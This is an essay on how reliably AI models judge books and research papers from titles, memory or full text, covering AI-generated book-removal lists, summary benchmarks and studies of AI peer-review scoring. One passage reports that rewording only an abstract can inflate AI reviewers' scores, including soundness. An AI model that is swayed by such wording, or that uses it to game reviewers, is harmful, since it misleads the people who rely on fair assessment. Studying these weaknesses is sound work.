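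Stroshane treats ChatGPT's answers as a rebuttal of the list. They do show how easily the prompt steers the verdict, but asking for a book's merits presupposes that it has some, just as asking for its offensive content presupposes that it is offensive. ChatGPT's praise of *Crank* is therefore no better evidence than the list. Stroshane argues more convincingly that if an AI finds no educational value in a book, the decision should go to a committee of trained educators and library workers who have the full text.

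### The Lowry Academy, Salford

The question asked at Mason City is on record, but much less is known about a case at the Lowry Academy, a state secondary school in Salford, England. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) describes the case from the perspective of the school's librarian, whose name it withholds. In November 2025 the headteacher objected to Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a book about online misogynist networks. The school began an audit of the library and opened an investigation into the librarian, who later resigned.

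The audit produced a spreadsheet of 193 entries, many of them single volumes of manga series, with a reason beside each title. *Twilight* was listed for "sexual tension" and violence involving vampires and werewolves. The reason given for *The Notebook*, that it is a romantic drama about love and memory loss, only describes the plot. The entry for *Soul Music*, a comic fantasy novel by Terry Pratchett, read "Adult audience content" and "may include sexual material, violence, abuse, substance misuse, or psychologically distressing themes".

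The School Libraries Group, a professional body for librarians, reviewed the spreadsheet and said none of this was true of *Soul Music*. The entry names no character, event or page, and its "may include" wording would fit almost any novel for adults. An internal school document acknowledged that AI had generated the categories, but its author considered them "broadly accurate".

The school disputes the librarian's account. It told The Mill, whose article *Revealed* first named the academy, that it had not banned any books. It said staff sorted the books into age-appropriate categories after the audit and returned them to the shelves, apart from "a very small number" that they judged unsuitable even for older children. It repeated the denial to Salford Now (2026). Index on Censorship's follow-up, *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026), quotes an email in which the school sent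 the librarian a list of books that its safeguarding lead "has removed from the library". Both accounts could be partly right, since the school may have removed the books and later returned most of them. Index accepts that some may have gone back.

AI's role is even less certain. Index attributes the categories to AI, while The Mill also describes the three broad criteria for removal as AI-generated. People seem to have picked at least some of the titles, since one school report mentions books removed because of "assumptions about potential themes" or because the safeguarding lead had classed them as adult. In those cases, AI may have supplied a reason for a decision someone had already made.

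None of these accounts identifies the AI tool, the prompt or any text that the school supplied. Staff may have entered only titles or added publishers' blurbs, or the tool may have searched the web. The *Soul Music* entry looks as if the model had little more than the label "adult" to work from, and the entry for *The Notebook* reads like a blurb. But a careless summary of the full novel might look much the same, so we can't tell from the wording whether the model had anything to read.

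### Tools that scan the text

Several newer products avoid part of this problem by working from the book itself, and 404 Media's *'BLOCKADE'* describes three of them. BLOCKADE, a script written for conservative campaigners, sends a PDF or e-book file to a model from OpenAI or xAI. It includes a list of roughly 300 words, each with a severity score that counts towards an overall rating, and it defines inappropriate content as "content offensive to conservative values". NarraTrue charges $5 for a scan and promises a spreadsheet of page numbers with verbatim excerpts. OnShelf, which the Texas company BookmarkED sells to school districts, combines AI analysis of a book's content with reports on what activists are saying about it and whether other districts have kept it.

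These outputs differ in how much a user can check. A user can compare a NarraTrue excerpt with the printed page in a minute. A BLOCKADE score includes nothing to look up, and the script instructs the model to leave out any explanation. OnShelf shows evidence about the text next to evidence about its reputation, so a librarian who relies on the dashboard may remove a book partly because other districts have done so. It is also unclear how much of each book OnShelf reads. A librarian in New Braunfels, Texas, wrote to colleagues in November 2025 that the product seemed to flag more each time they ran it.

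Under a law like Iowa's, a single passage can disqualify a book, so the right kind of evidence is a scan with page numbers, not ChatGPT's yes or no about a title. If a scan had listed a page of *Friday Night Lights*, Exman could have checked that page and seen the mistake. A scan that finds nothing is harder to verify, because someone has to read the whole book to be sure that the scanner missed nothing. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature (2025) would have had a state agency audit at least 5% of AI-rated library materials every quarter. If the auditors read the books, they could estimate how often the ratings are wrong in either direction.

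Finding a passage is also easier than deciding whether it meets a legal definition. Brooke Stephens, who runs the campaign site Rated Books, has tried several models on Utah's law, which treats certain sexual depictions as harmful to minors regardless of the book's literary merit. She reports that they tend to find violations where she would not. Her report is notable because she wants more books removed, but it is her impression and not a measurement.

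A scan for passages can't establish what a book is worth. New Braunfels staff had agreed to judge each book as a whole and to act only if the flagged material was pervasive, but the librarian's impression was that the software flagged a book if it had "any content at all". Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* describes childhood sexual assault, so a scanner is correct to flag the passage, but it would produce the same kind of entry for a pornographic novel. Exman complains that Iowa's law also lumps the two together. To tell them apart, a reader has to know why the scene is there, how the book treats it and what happens to the girl afterwards, and most of that is outside the excerpt.

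Jessica Horton, who monitors book challenges in her children's Utah school district, told 404 Media that she had overturned some removals on appeal because the review committees had relied on excerpts taken out of context. A model with the full text could at least try to judge a scene in context, if someone asked it how the scene fits into the book and not just where it is.

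## Does giving a model the full book improve its account of it?

A model with the whole novel in its context can look up what surrounds a disputed scene, but it may not use the rest of the book well. Researchers have tested this mostly with plot summaries, which are easier to compare than verdicts. In the main experiment, summaries written with the full text were usually more complete than those written from memory, but the reverse was true for a few classics.

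### Twenty-five classics, summarised twice

The experiment grew out of the memory-only study by Coronado-Blázquez that produced Franklod Farnsworth and his time machine. Summaries of most of the fifty books averaged between 6 and 7 out of 10, and the highest average was 7.46, for *Pride and Prejudice*. A 6 meant that a summary had most major plot points but missed key details or characters. One judge gave GPT-4o-mini's account of *Catch-22* a 7 even though it left out Snowden, the airman whose death changes how the hero sees the war. Because the models worked only from memory, the scores could not be used to measure how much the text would have helped.

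*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, including Coronado-Blázquez, 2026) compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. The study used 25 famous public-domain works and two models with million-token context windows, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longest work, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, runs to nearly half a million words, or about 600,000 tokens. Each model summarized every book five times from memory, given only the title and author, and five times from the full text, without the title or author. Both prompts asked for a very detailed account of the plot. The prompt with the text also told the model not to use anything it already knew about the book.

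The same two models then acted as judges. A judge compared each memory summary, I₁ to I₅, with each text summary, E₁ to E₅. It gave s = 1 if the memory summary was more complete, −1 if the text summary was, and 0 for a tie. The book's score is the sum over all 25 pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ s(Iᵢ, Eⱼ), with i and j running from 1 to 5

A score of −25 means that the summary written from the text won every comparison, and +25 means that the summary written from memory did. Fu and colleagues ran everything at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Two writers, two judges and two temperatures give eight averages across the 25 books, and all eight were negative, so the summaries written from the text did better overall. Many books scored below −20, which means that the text summary won more than 20 of the 25 comparisons. The gap was smaller when Gemini wrote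 the summaries and when GPT-4.1 judged them.

### Where memory won

Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25, strongly in favour of memory. GPT-4.1's summaries of the same two works scored between −3 and −25. Scores for *Ulysses* were in favour of memory in most combinations, though they changed a lot with the temperature. Summaries of *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some pairings of writer and judge.

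Fu and colleagues read a sample of the summaries for these four works and broadly agreed with the judges. Some of Gemini's text-based summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although the model had not hit its output limit. When given the text, Gemini tended to go through a book chapter by chapter, and Dante's poem has a hundred cantos. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to map the nonlinear story of *Ulysses*. They also suggest that working from memory avoided the "lost in the middle" problem for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, in which a model makes poor use of material in the middle of a long input.

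These explanations came after the results, and they fit some of the books better than others. *Hamlet* is one of the shortest works in the set, so length can't explain its result. *Don Quixote* is also very long, *The Iliad* is an epic poem and *A Doll's House* is a play, yet Fu and colleagues single out none of them as exceptions. GPT-4.1 received the same Dante and Shakespeare texts, and the summaries it wrote from them came out ahead, so the problem lay at least partly in how Gemini handled the text.

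The scoring also magnifies the effect of a single bad summary, because each summary is used in five comparisons. If the summaries written with the text would otherwise win all 25 comparisons, one broken summary among them moves the score from −25 to −15, and three move it to +5. For Gemini to score 19, the summaries written from memory must have won at least 19 comparisons, so its trouble can't have been confined to one or two unlucky runs.

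### What the judges were comparing

The judges saw the two summaries but not the book, and they had to pick the more complete summary, not the more accurate one. They could therefore count an invented event as something the other summary had missed. In the earlier study, Llama 3.1-8b wrote an account of *Brave New World* in which Lenina is married to Henry Foster and John leads the tribe. Gemini 2.0 caught both errors because Coronado-Blázquez had supplied a human-written summary for comparison. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have probably learned enough about these classics to notice some inventions, but they had no instruction to deduct points for them.

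This flaw presumably favored the summaries written from memory, since a model without the text has more gaps to fill. Other features of the design could have favored either kind of summary. Longer summaries tend to score higher on a test of completeness. The published prompt also always puts the memory summary first, so a judge that favored either position would have biased all the scores in the same direction. The sample that people read is somewhat reassuring, but it came from the four exceptions and not from the books where the summary written from the text did better.

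A larger difficulty is that the text summaries did not come from the text alone. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not remove that information, as the summary that turned "you-know-who" back into "Voldemort" showed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used forecasting questions to measure how well such instructions work. Nine models answered about 200 questions on events from before the end of their training data and about 275 on events after it. The prompt told them to use only what people knew before 2023. If they had complied fully, they would have forecast both groups of events equally well. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the two groups.

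The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data covered that period did clearly better, although the two were about equally good on events that neither had seen. The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the knowledge they had been told not to use. In models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning was free of such knowledge, yet these models had the larger gaps. The instruction also closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics. Li and colleagues link this difference to the heavy coverage of events such as elections. If heavy coverage is the reason, a famous novel should also be especially hard for a model to ignore.

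The experiment compares a model's account of a book from memory with its account when it also has the text. Most users face this choice, so the result is useful to them. It is much less informative about how well a model would summarise a book that was new to it. The model would have almost nothing to recall about such a book, so it would have to read the text without help from memory.

*Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are both in the set, and a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reproduce nearly all of each. These 25 famous books therefore show memory at close to its best, yet the two models still gave better accounts on average when they had the text. The advantage should be larger for an ordinary book. However, both models date from 2025, and nobody has shown whether the four exceptions would still be exceptions with models from late 2026.

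### Questions instead of summaries

Questions with a definite answer can be graded without judging whether an account is complete. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 such questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, using passages from the books and plot descriptions from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. GPT-4.1 answered 4.4% correctly from memory and 72.1% with the full text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5% to 6% from memory and 68% to 72.5% with the text, depending on whether it reasoned before answering.

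These gaps are so wide partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 11,584, had four leading models answer them without the books, and threw out every question that any model got right, which removed most of them. So at least one model could answer most questions of this kind about well-known novels from memory, and the wide gaps come from the rest. The researchers also based the questions on encyclopedia summaries, so they cover events that the summary writers thought worth including. The full text could help even more with scenes that no summary mentions.

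The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found 95 fully correct. One of the paper's example questions is about how Toad escapes from a train, but it wrongly attributes the scene to *Oliver Twist*.

### Why a fact on the page supports more inferences

A model may be able to do less with a fact it learned in training than with the same fact in its context. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models, which means giving finished models some further training, on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then give the film when asked about the name, but not the name when asked about the film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more likely than a random one.

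This happens because training on the sentence makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't automatically make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use both halves, whichever order the question mentions them in. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of training tokens don't remove the problem, because a few facts get most of the mentions and the rest appear rarely. They reduced it by also training models on text with the word order reversed.

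In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. On the celebrity questions, the model was almost always right with the facts in context and almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Each question had four names to choose from, so guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose names that it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards wrong names as well as a failure to make the inference.

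The same difference appeared when the model had to combine facts. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it should conclude that all troff are yomp. On such problems, the model scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much higher with the statements in context. Understanding a novel often requires combining facts in this way. An early chapter may mention that a character can't swim, and in a much later one he may claim that he swam ashore. A model with both chapters in context can connect them, while a model that learned the two facts separately may repeat each one without recognizing that the character lied.

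Fine-tuning alone did, however, produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning material. The resulting model often did better than one with the facts in context. Study guides, reviews and student essays may do something similar for the classics by stating outright what a reader would otherwise have to work out. That would help explain why models did so well from memory on *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, but they would get no such help with a novel that hardly anyone has written about.

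The study used a single model, mostly nonsense words, and fine-tuning instead of the much longer original training, so the size of the effect may be different for real books. In the largest tests, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, partly because of interference as the context grew.

### How long inputs fail

The simplest way that giving a model the full book can fail is that the book doesn't fit in its context window. The English novels in *SagaScale* average more than 250,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4, which has a 200,000-token window, scored only 13% to 14% with full texts because Du and colleagues counted every oversized book as a failure.

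Even among books that fit, accuracy fell as the novels grew longer for GPT-4.1, its smaller version and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that the position of a passage within a novel also affects how well models understand it. Some models also failed to follow an instruction that requires no understanding of the novel. In Du and colleagues' full-text runs, OpenAI's o1 broke a simple rule about formatting the answer 31% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 broke it about 26% of the time.

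Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Its accuracy stayed steady for books of up to a million tokens, and it answered 79.6% of the questions correctly. It is stronger than the related Gemini model that Fu and colleagues used, so the trouble with *The Count of Monte Cristo* may reflect the limits of particular models more than a general problem with long books.

### Reading only the relevant parts

A model can search a book, read a few passages, and search again instead of taking in the whole text at once. Du and colleagues let models make up to eight searches, each returning three passages of 512 tokens. Models that could handle the book's full length did clearly better when given all of it. GPT-4.1 scored 72.1% with the whole book and 58.1% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with the whole book and 60.6% with search.

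Models can even do worse with selected passages than with no text. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a character's invented backstory was consistent with a novel. In one backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, enters university at 12 and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. The novel never mentions this, but it suits the character, so the right answer is "consistent". The researchers found that judging 88% of the backstories required evidence from more than one part of the book.

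Forty retrieved passages raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 57.8 to 62.9 out of 100, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7. When given passages, the models more often rejected a backstory over a minor or debatable inconsistency. On a sample of 100 backstories, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69% of the time without the text, but right for valid reasons only 43% of the time. People familiar with the books scored 82% and 79%.

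Selective reading looks much stronger with more recent models and better tools. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored documents as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol search them with ordinary text commands. The models could read up to 8,000 characters at a time, and their context was capped at 16,000 tokens in the runs below. The comparison runs put the documents directly into the prompt.

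| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2: varied long documents | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR: sets of real reports | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG: financial reports, legal cases, papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| BABILong: facts hidden in book text | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

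Part of selective reading's advantage on BABILong probably comes from documents that were too long to give the models whole. The benchmark's documents came in five lengths, from 64,000 tokens to a million. If each length had an equal share of the questions, the longest documents alone would have added 200,000 tokens to the average input. The full-input runs averaged about 130,000, so the models apparently did not receive all of the longest documents whole. AA-LCR is a fairer comparison because its document sets average about 100,000 tokens and fit both models' context windows. On that benchmark, selective reading helped Opus 4.5 by 19 points and GPT 5.6 Sol by only one.

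The models that read selectively also did more work before answering. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 generated roughly 200 tokens per question when it had the full input and about 4,000 when it searched. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra reasoning and checking, which a model could also do with the whole document in its context.

Every test in the table uses a specific question, which suggests what to search for. A request to summarise a novel or say whether it is any good gives less guidance. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long context, and judging a whole book is plausibly one of them. An agent that knows a famous novel by reputation may search for the scenes it remembers and quote them accurately. Its memory would then determine which passages it used, and it might never read a scene that the reviewers hadn't mentioned.

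## Do models that grade research papers rely on the full paper?

A model can grade a research paper from the full text or from only the title and abstract, the authors' own summary. In most studies, scores based on the full text agreed with experts' scores no better, or only slightly better, than scores based on the title and abstract. This is surprising because the full text also contains the methods, data and reasoning that a careful reader needs to check the paper's claims.

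Much of this research comes from the UK, where universities submit their staff's best work to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that helps decide how much public funding they get. Experts score each output from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. The 2021 exercise covered 185,594 outputs, so researchers want to know whether a model could do some of the scoring. Funders face a similar choice between giving a model full grant proposals or only their summaries.

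### The abstract against the full text

In *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) tested a small version of GPT-4o on submissions to three venues that publish their reviews. The model scored each paper 30 times, and the researchers averaged the scores because averages usually agree better with human scores than single scores do. The table shows their results for two of the venues and two earlier results they cite. A correlation of 1 means the model and the humans put the papers in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

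| Papers | Title and abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| 51 published articles by one author (earlier study) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Submissions to ICLR 2017 (earlier study) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Submissions to ICLR 2017 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Submissions to F1000Research | 0.00 | 0.09 |

ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference, and F1000Research is a platform that posts papers before anyone has reviewed them. The two ICLR results conflict, so the effect of the full text seems to depend partly on how researchers run the test. The F1000Research result is weak evidence either way, because even when the model had the full text, 244 of the 250 papers averaged exactly the middle recommendation, "approved with reservations".

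Reviewers for the third venue, the journal SciPost Physics, score four qualities separately. Giving the model the full text improved its agreement with them on clarity, reduced it on validity, and made no difference on originality or significance. The drop on validity is odd, because checking whether an argument is valid should require reading it. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that the mathematics, or the typesetting code in which it was supplied, confused the model. The model declined to give a score in 4% of attempts. The full-text sample had only 104 papers, so the differences are uncertain.

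*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, January 2026) used ratings that no model could have found online. They covered 58 journal articles by staff of the University of Sheffield's Information School, which had rated the articles privately in preparation for the REF. GPT-4o, its smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the articles from the title and abstract, from the full text, and from the full text without references. Gemini also scored them from the PDFs. Each of these ten combinations of model and input scored every article 30 times.

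All ten sets of scores correlated positively with the school's ratings, and no type of input was consistently best. The PDFs were the only input with the text, figures and references together, yet they produced the third-lowest correlation. With 58 articles, the study could easily have missed a real difference between inputs.

ChatGPT gave higher scores when it had the full text. The lowest average score that either ChatGPT model gave any article was 2.13 out of 4 with abstracts and 2.89 with longer texts. The higher scores did not agree any better with the school's ratings. Gemini barely distinguished between the articles, and 95% of its 1,740 answers about the PDFs were exactly 3.

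The written reports benefited more clearly from the full text. Given only the abstract of one study, ChatGPT said that the study needed more detail on its sample size, participants and data coding, though the article included these details. Langfeldt and colleagues saw such mistakes only in reports based on abstracts. Supplying the whole paper is therefore more useful for an author who wants good criticism than for an administrator who wants a ranking.

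A model can also compare papers instead of scoring them one by one, which prevents it from giving them all the same safe score. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini up to ten pages of each of two ICLR 2025 submissions and had it choose the better one. They ran 20,000 of these comparisons on a sample of 1,000 papers and built a ranking from the choices. The ranking put an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure alone does not show how much the pages after the abstract contributed.

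### How researchers measure agreement

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Researchers rank the papers once by the model's scores and once by the experts' scores. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a paper's two positions and n is the number of papers. Suppose experts give four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model gives them 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. The order is the same, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, although the model has given the weakest paper 5 points too many.

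Real models also bunch their scores together. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear accepts. When two models scored the text alone, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

Researchers also need expert scores for comparison, and these are often unavailable. The REF destroyed its scores for individual outputs before it published the 2021 results, but it published how many outputs from each department received each score. Many studies therefore give every article the average score of the department that submitted it. If half of a department's articles earned 4* and half earned 2*, these studies give every article a 3, a score none of them earned.

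Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, argue that using departmental averages in place of individual scores usually weakens correlations without creating false ones, provided that nothing else biases the results. They compared the two measures on 500 articles from each of six health and life science fields and found broadly similar patterns. However, the individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates of what the REF would have given, so the comparison is not an independent check.

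Departmental averages can also make a model look better than it is. Thelwall and Yaghi's *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) covers all 34 REF subject areas, with up to 200 articles in each. Half the articles came from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest, which makes the correlations larger than they would be across all departments. ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts. Its scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in every area except clinical medicine (−0.12), ranging from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience.

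Even perfectly accurate article scores would not have a correlation of 1 with departmental averages, because strong departments also submit weaker papers. Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the highest correlation to expect from accurate scores by drawing article scores at random from each department's published results. In many fields, ChatGPT came implausibly close to that limit. But the limit applies only if the model judges articles without detecting which department they came from. A model that can tell strong departments from weak ones can correlate strongly with departmental averages without judging individual articles accurately.

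The psychology result shows how this could happen. The top department's articles were mostly neuroscience from Imperial College London, such as studies of nerve regeneration in rodents. The low-scoring departments submitted social science, including a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. A model that preferred laboratory research to interviews would have separated the two groups. ChatGPT might also have learned the public REF results in training, although none of its reports mentioned them. The Sheffield ratings were neither public nor departmental averages, and ChatGPT's scores still correlated moderately with them, so its apparent skill is not entirely an artefact of the method.

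Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' average agreement was 0.17 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts disagree this much about a paper, part of any difference between a model's grade and an expert's is due to variation among experts.

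### What a correlation cannot show about one paper

A model can match the experts' average score, their score for each paper, or the order in which they rank the papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) treats these as separate claims, and a rank correlation is evidence only for the last. In the Sheffield study, GPT-4o gave an average score of 3.77 to the full text of an article that the school had rated at the second-lowest of its four levels, and 3.17 to one rated at the highest. The correlation across 58 articles can be positive despite many errors like these.

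*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) shows that a model's scores can lead to poor decisions about which papers to accept. A small version of GPT-4o rated 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts, and its scores correlated at 0.42 with the reviewers' averages. Huang and Zhou then counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance. The model scored below 6 on only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had also scored below 6. Its decisions were right for 42% of the submissions, while rejecting every paper would have been right for 60%.

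The sample also made the ordering look better than it would be at a real conference. Huang and Zhou had chosen papers from across the whole range of scores, but most real submissions are closer together in quality, which makes them harder to rank. On all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlation fell to 0.20. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

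Lowering all the model's scores, or raising the cut-off, can fix some of the bad decisions. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the model rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers, agreement on decisions rose from almost zero to 0.11 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.34 for a single human reviewer. A conference would have to estimate in advance what share to reject.

Even a model that separates good papers from bad ones may miss finer differences. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), model ratings distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones but, unlike human ratings, did not distinguish papers the conference chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters.

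### Equal agreement, different winners

If abstracts and full texts produce equally good correlations, it is tempting to conclude that the model judges each paper in much the same way from either one. The mathematics doesn't support this. Suppose the abstract scores have a correlation of a with the experts' scores and the full-text scores have a correlation of b. The correlation between the two sets of model scores can then be anywhere between

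ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1. So the two inputs could produce identical rankings, or they could favour quite different papers while being wrong equally often.

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, September 2026) found that giving models the full text instead of only the title and abstract raised scores more for some topics than for others. Two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, each scored 73,489 articles from fifteen life science journals, five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text. The full text raised GPT-OSS's average score from 2.46 to 2.61 and Gemma's from 2.69 to 2.94.

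With GPT-OSS, work on food quality gained more than average from the full text, and work on machine learning gained less. With Gemma, soil research gained more and randomised trials gained less. Thelwall also split the articles into two halves by how well each did from its abstract compared with its full text. For Gemma, the word "patients" appeared in 31.9% of titles and abstracts in the half that did relatively better from abstracts, and in 22.2% in the other half.

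Machine-learning papers benefited least from the full text with GPT-OSS, although they are complicated. This counts against the idea that complicated research benefits most because it is hard to summarise. Thelwall suggests that models may fail to follow complex methods and treat a detailed account of them as a sign of quality. That might explain why scores rise overall, but not obviously why machine learning gains so little.

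These articles had no expert scores, so the study cannot show whether abstracts or full texts give fairer results. At least one must be biased, because their results conflict on the same topics. A university that switched from abstracts to full texts might favour different researchers even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Does the abstract inform the model or persuade it?

Abstracts may do so well simply because they state the question, the method and the main result, which may be most of the information required for a rough score. Peer reviewers have also already checked many of the claims in the abstracts of published articles. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that human experts in the REF also often rely on titles and abstracts when a paper is outside their specialism.

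If peer review is what makes abstracts reliable, the full text should matter more for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The ICLR and F1000Research results loosely fit this, because the full text helped with new submissions in both. But the earlier ICLR study found the reverse, and the full text of new physics submissions made validity scores worse.

Another explanation is that the model guesses from the authors' own claims. Langfeldt and colleagues show that a model can reach the same level of agreement from the title and abstract alone as it does with the full text. They conclude that its scores must be guesses, but the model may still use the full text when it has it. Evidence on the wording of abstracts is more useful here, because wording can change while the research stays the same.

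Kousha and Thelwall's work on style covers 99,277 REF articles. In clinical medicine, average sentence length in the abstract had a correlation of 0.27 with ChatGPT's score but only 0.04 with the departmental average. For the 500 clinical medicine articles with individual scores, the correlations were 0.31 with ChatGPT's score and 0.15 with the human estimate. Long sentences may be more common in better papers, but ChatGPT's scores follow sentence length more closely than the human scores do.

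In October 2026 the same researchers studied claims of novelty. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) uses a list of 282 three-word phrases, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. ChatGPT scored these articles 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale in all four broad REF subject groups.

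Articles with a novelty phrase scored higher mainly for originality. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. ChatGPT was evidently not just giving confident writing higher marks for everything. But we would also expect this pattern if the claims of novelty were true.

Kousha and Thelwall tried to separate these explanations by comparing each article's rank under ChatGPT with its rank by departmental average. Articles with novelty phrases did relatively better under ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 subject areas, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But a departmental average gives every article from a department the same score, however original it is. Articles that really are original would therefore also rank higher under any judge who could recognise their originality than by departmental average.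 Kousha and Thelwall say they have not shown that the phrases caused the higher scores.

Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the wording. In June 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording just the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's tokens, can raise the scores that AI reviewers give the whole paper. Scores for soundness could rise too, although the experiments and analyses had not changed. The increase was statistically clear for only a minority of the papers, most of which were conference submissions.

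This is the strongest evidence that abstracts influence models through their wording, because the models had the rest of the paper and could have checked the abstract against it. But the abstracts may also have given the models real information about quality. Huang and Zhou's results fit either explanation. Model scores based on abstracts had an average correlation of 0.33 with human scores, compared with 0.18 for scores based on summaries that a model wrote from the full paper. Researchers may have chosen more informative details for their abstracts than the model chose for its summaries, or they may have presented their work more attractively. The summaries also lost information from the papers, so this was not a test of abstracts against full papers.

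Abstracts can also state findings more confidently than the full papers do. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly each article stated its main result in different sections. In fields other than the humanities and social sciences, authors tended to state the result more firmly in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion, where they usually explain the limits of their findings. A model that works from abstracts alone would miss many of those qualifications. Some of the resulting errors may cancel out when the model ranks hundreds of papers, but they can't when a hiring committee asks about one candidate's paper.

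### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper by withdrawing it after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A retraction is among the most important facts for judging a paper, but the paper's original text cannot mention it. A model can have this information only if it learned it in training, receives a copy marked as retracted, or looks the paper up.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) tested three open models without internet access on 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusually heavy attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models had a good chance of having seen news of the retractions. Each model received an article's title and abstract and had to say whether the article had been retracted.

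| Model | Retracted articles identified |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models identified the same 14 articles. Independent guesses at these rates would have produced less than one such match on average, so the models evidently had some knowledge of retractions. But all three missed 125 of the 161 articles, so asking several models instead of one would not have helped much.

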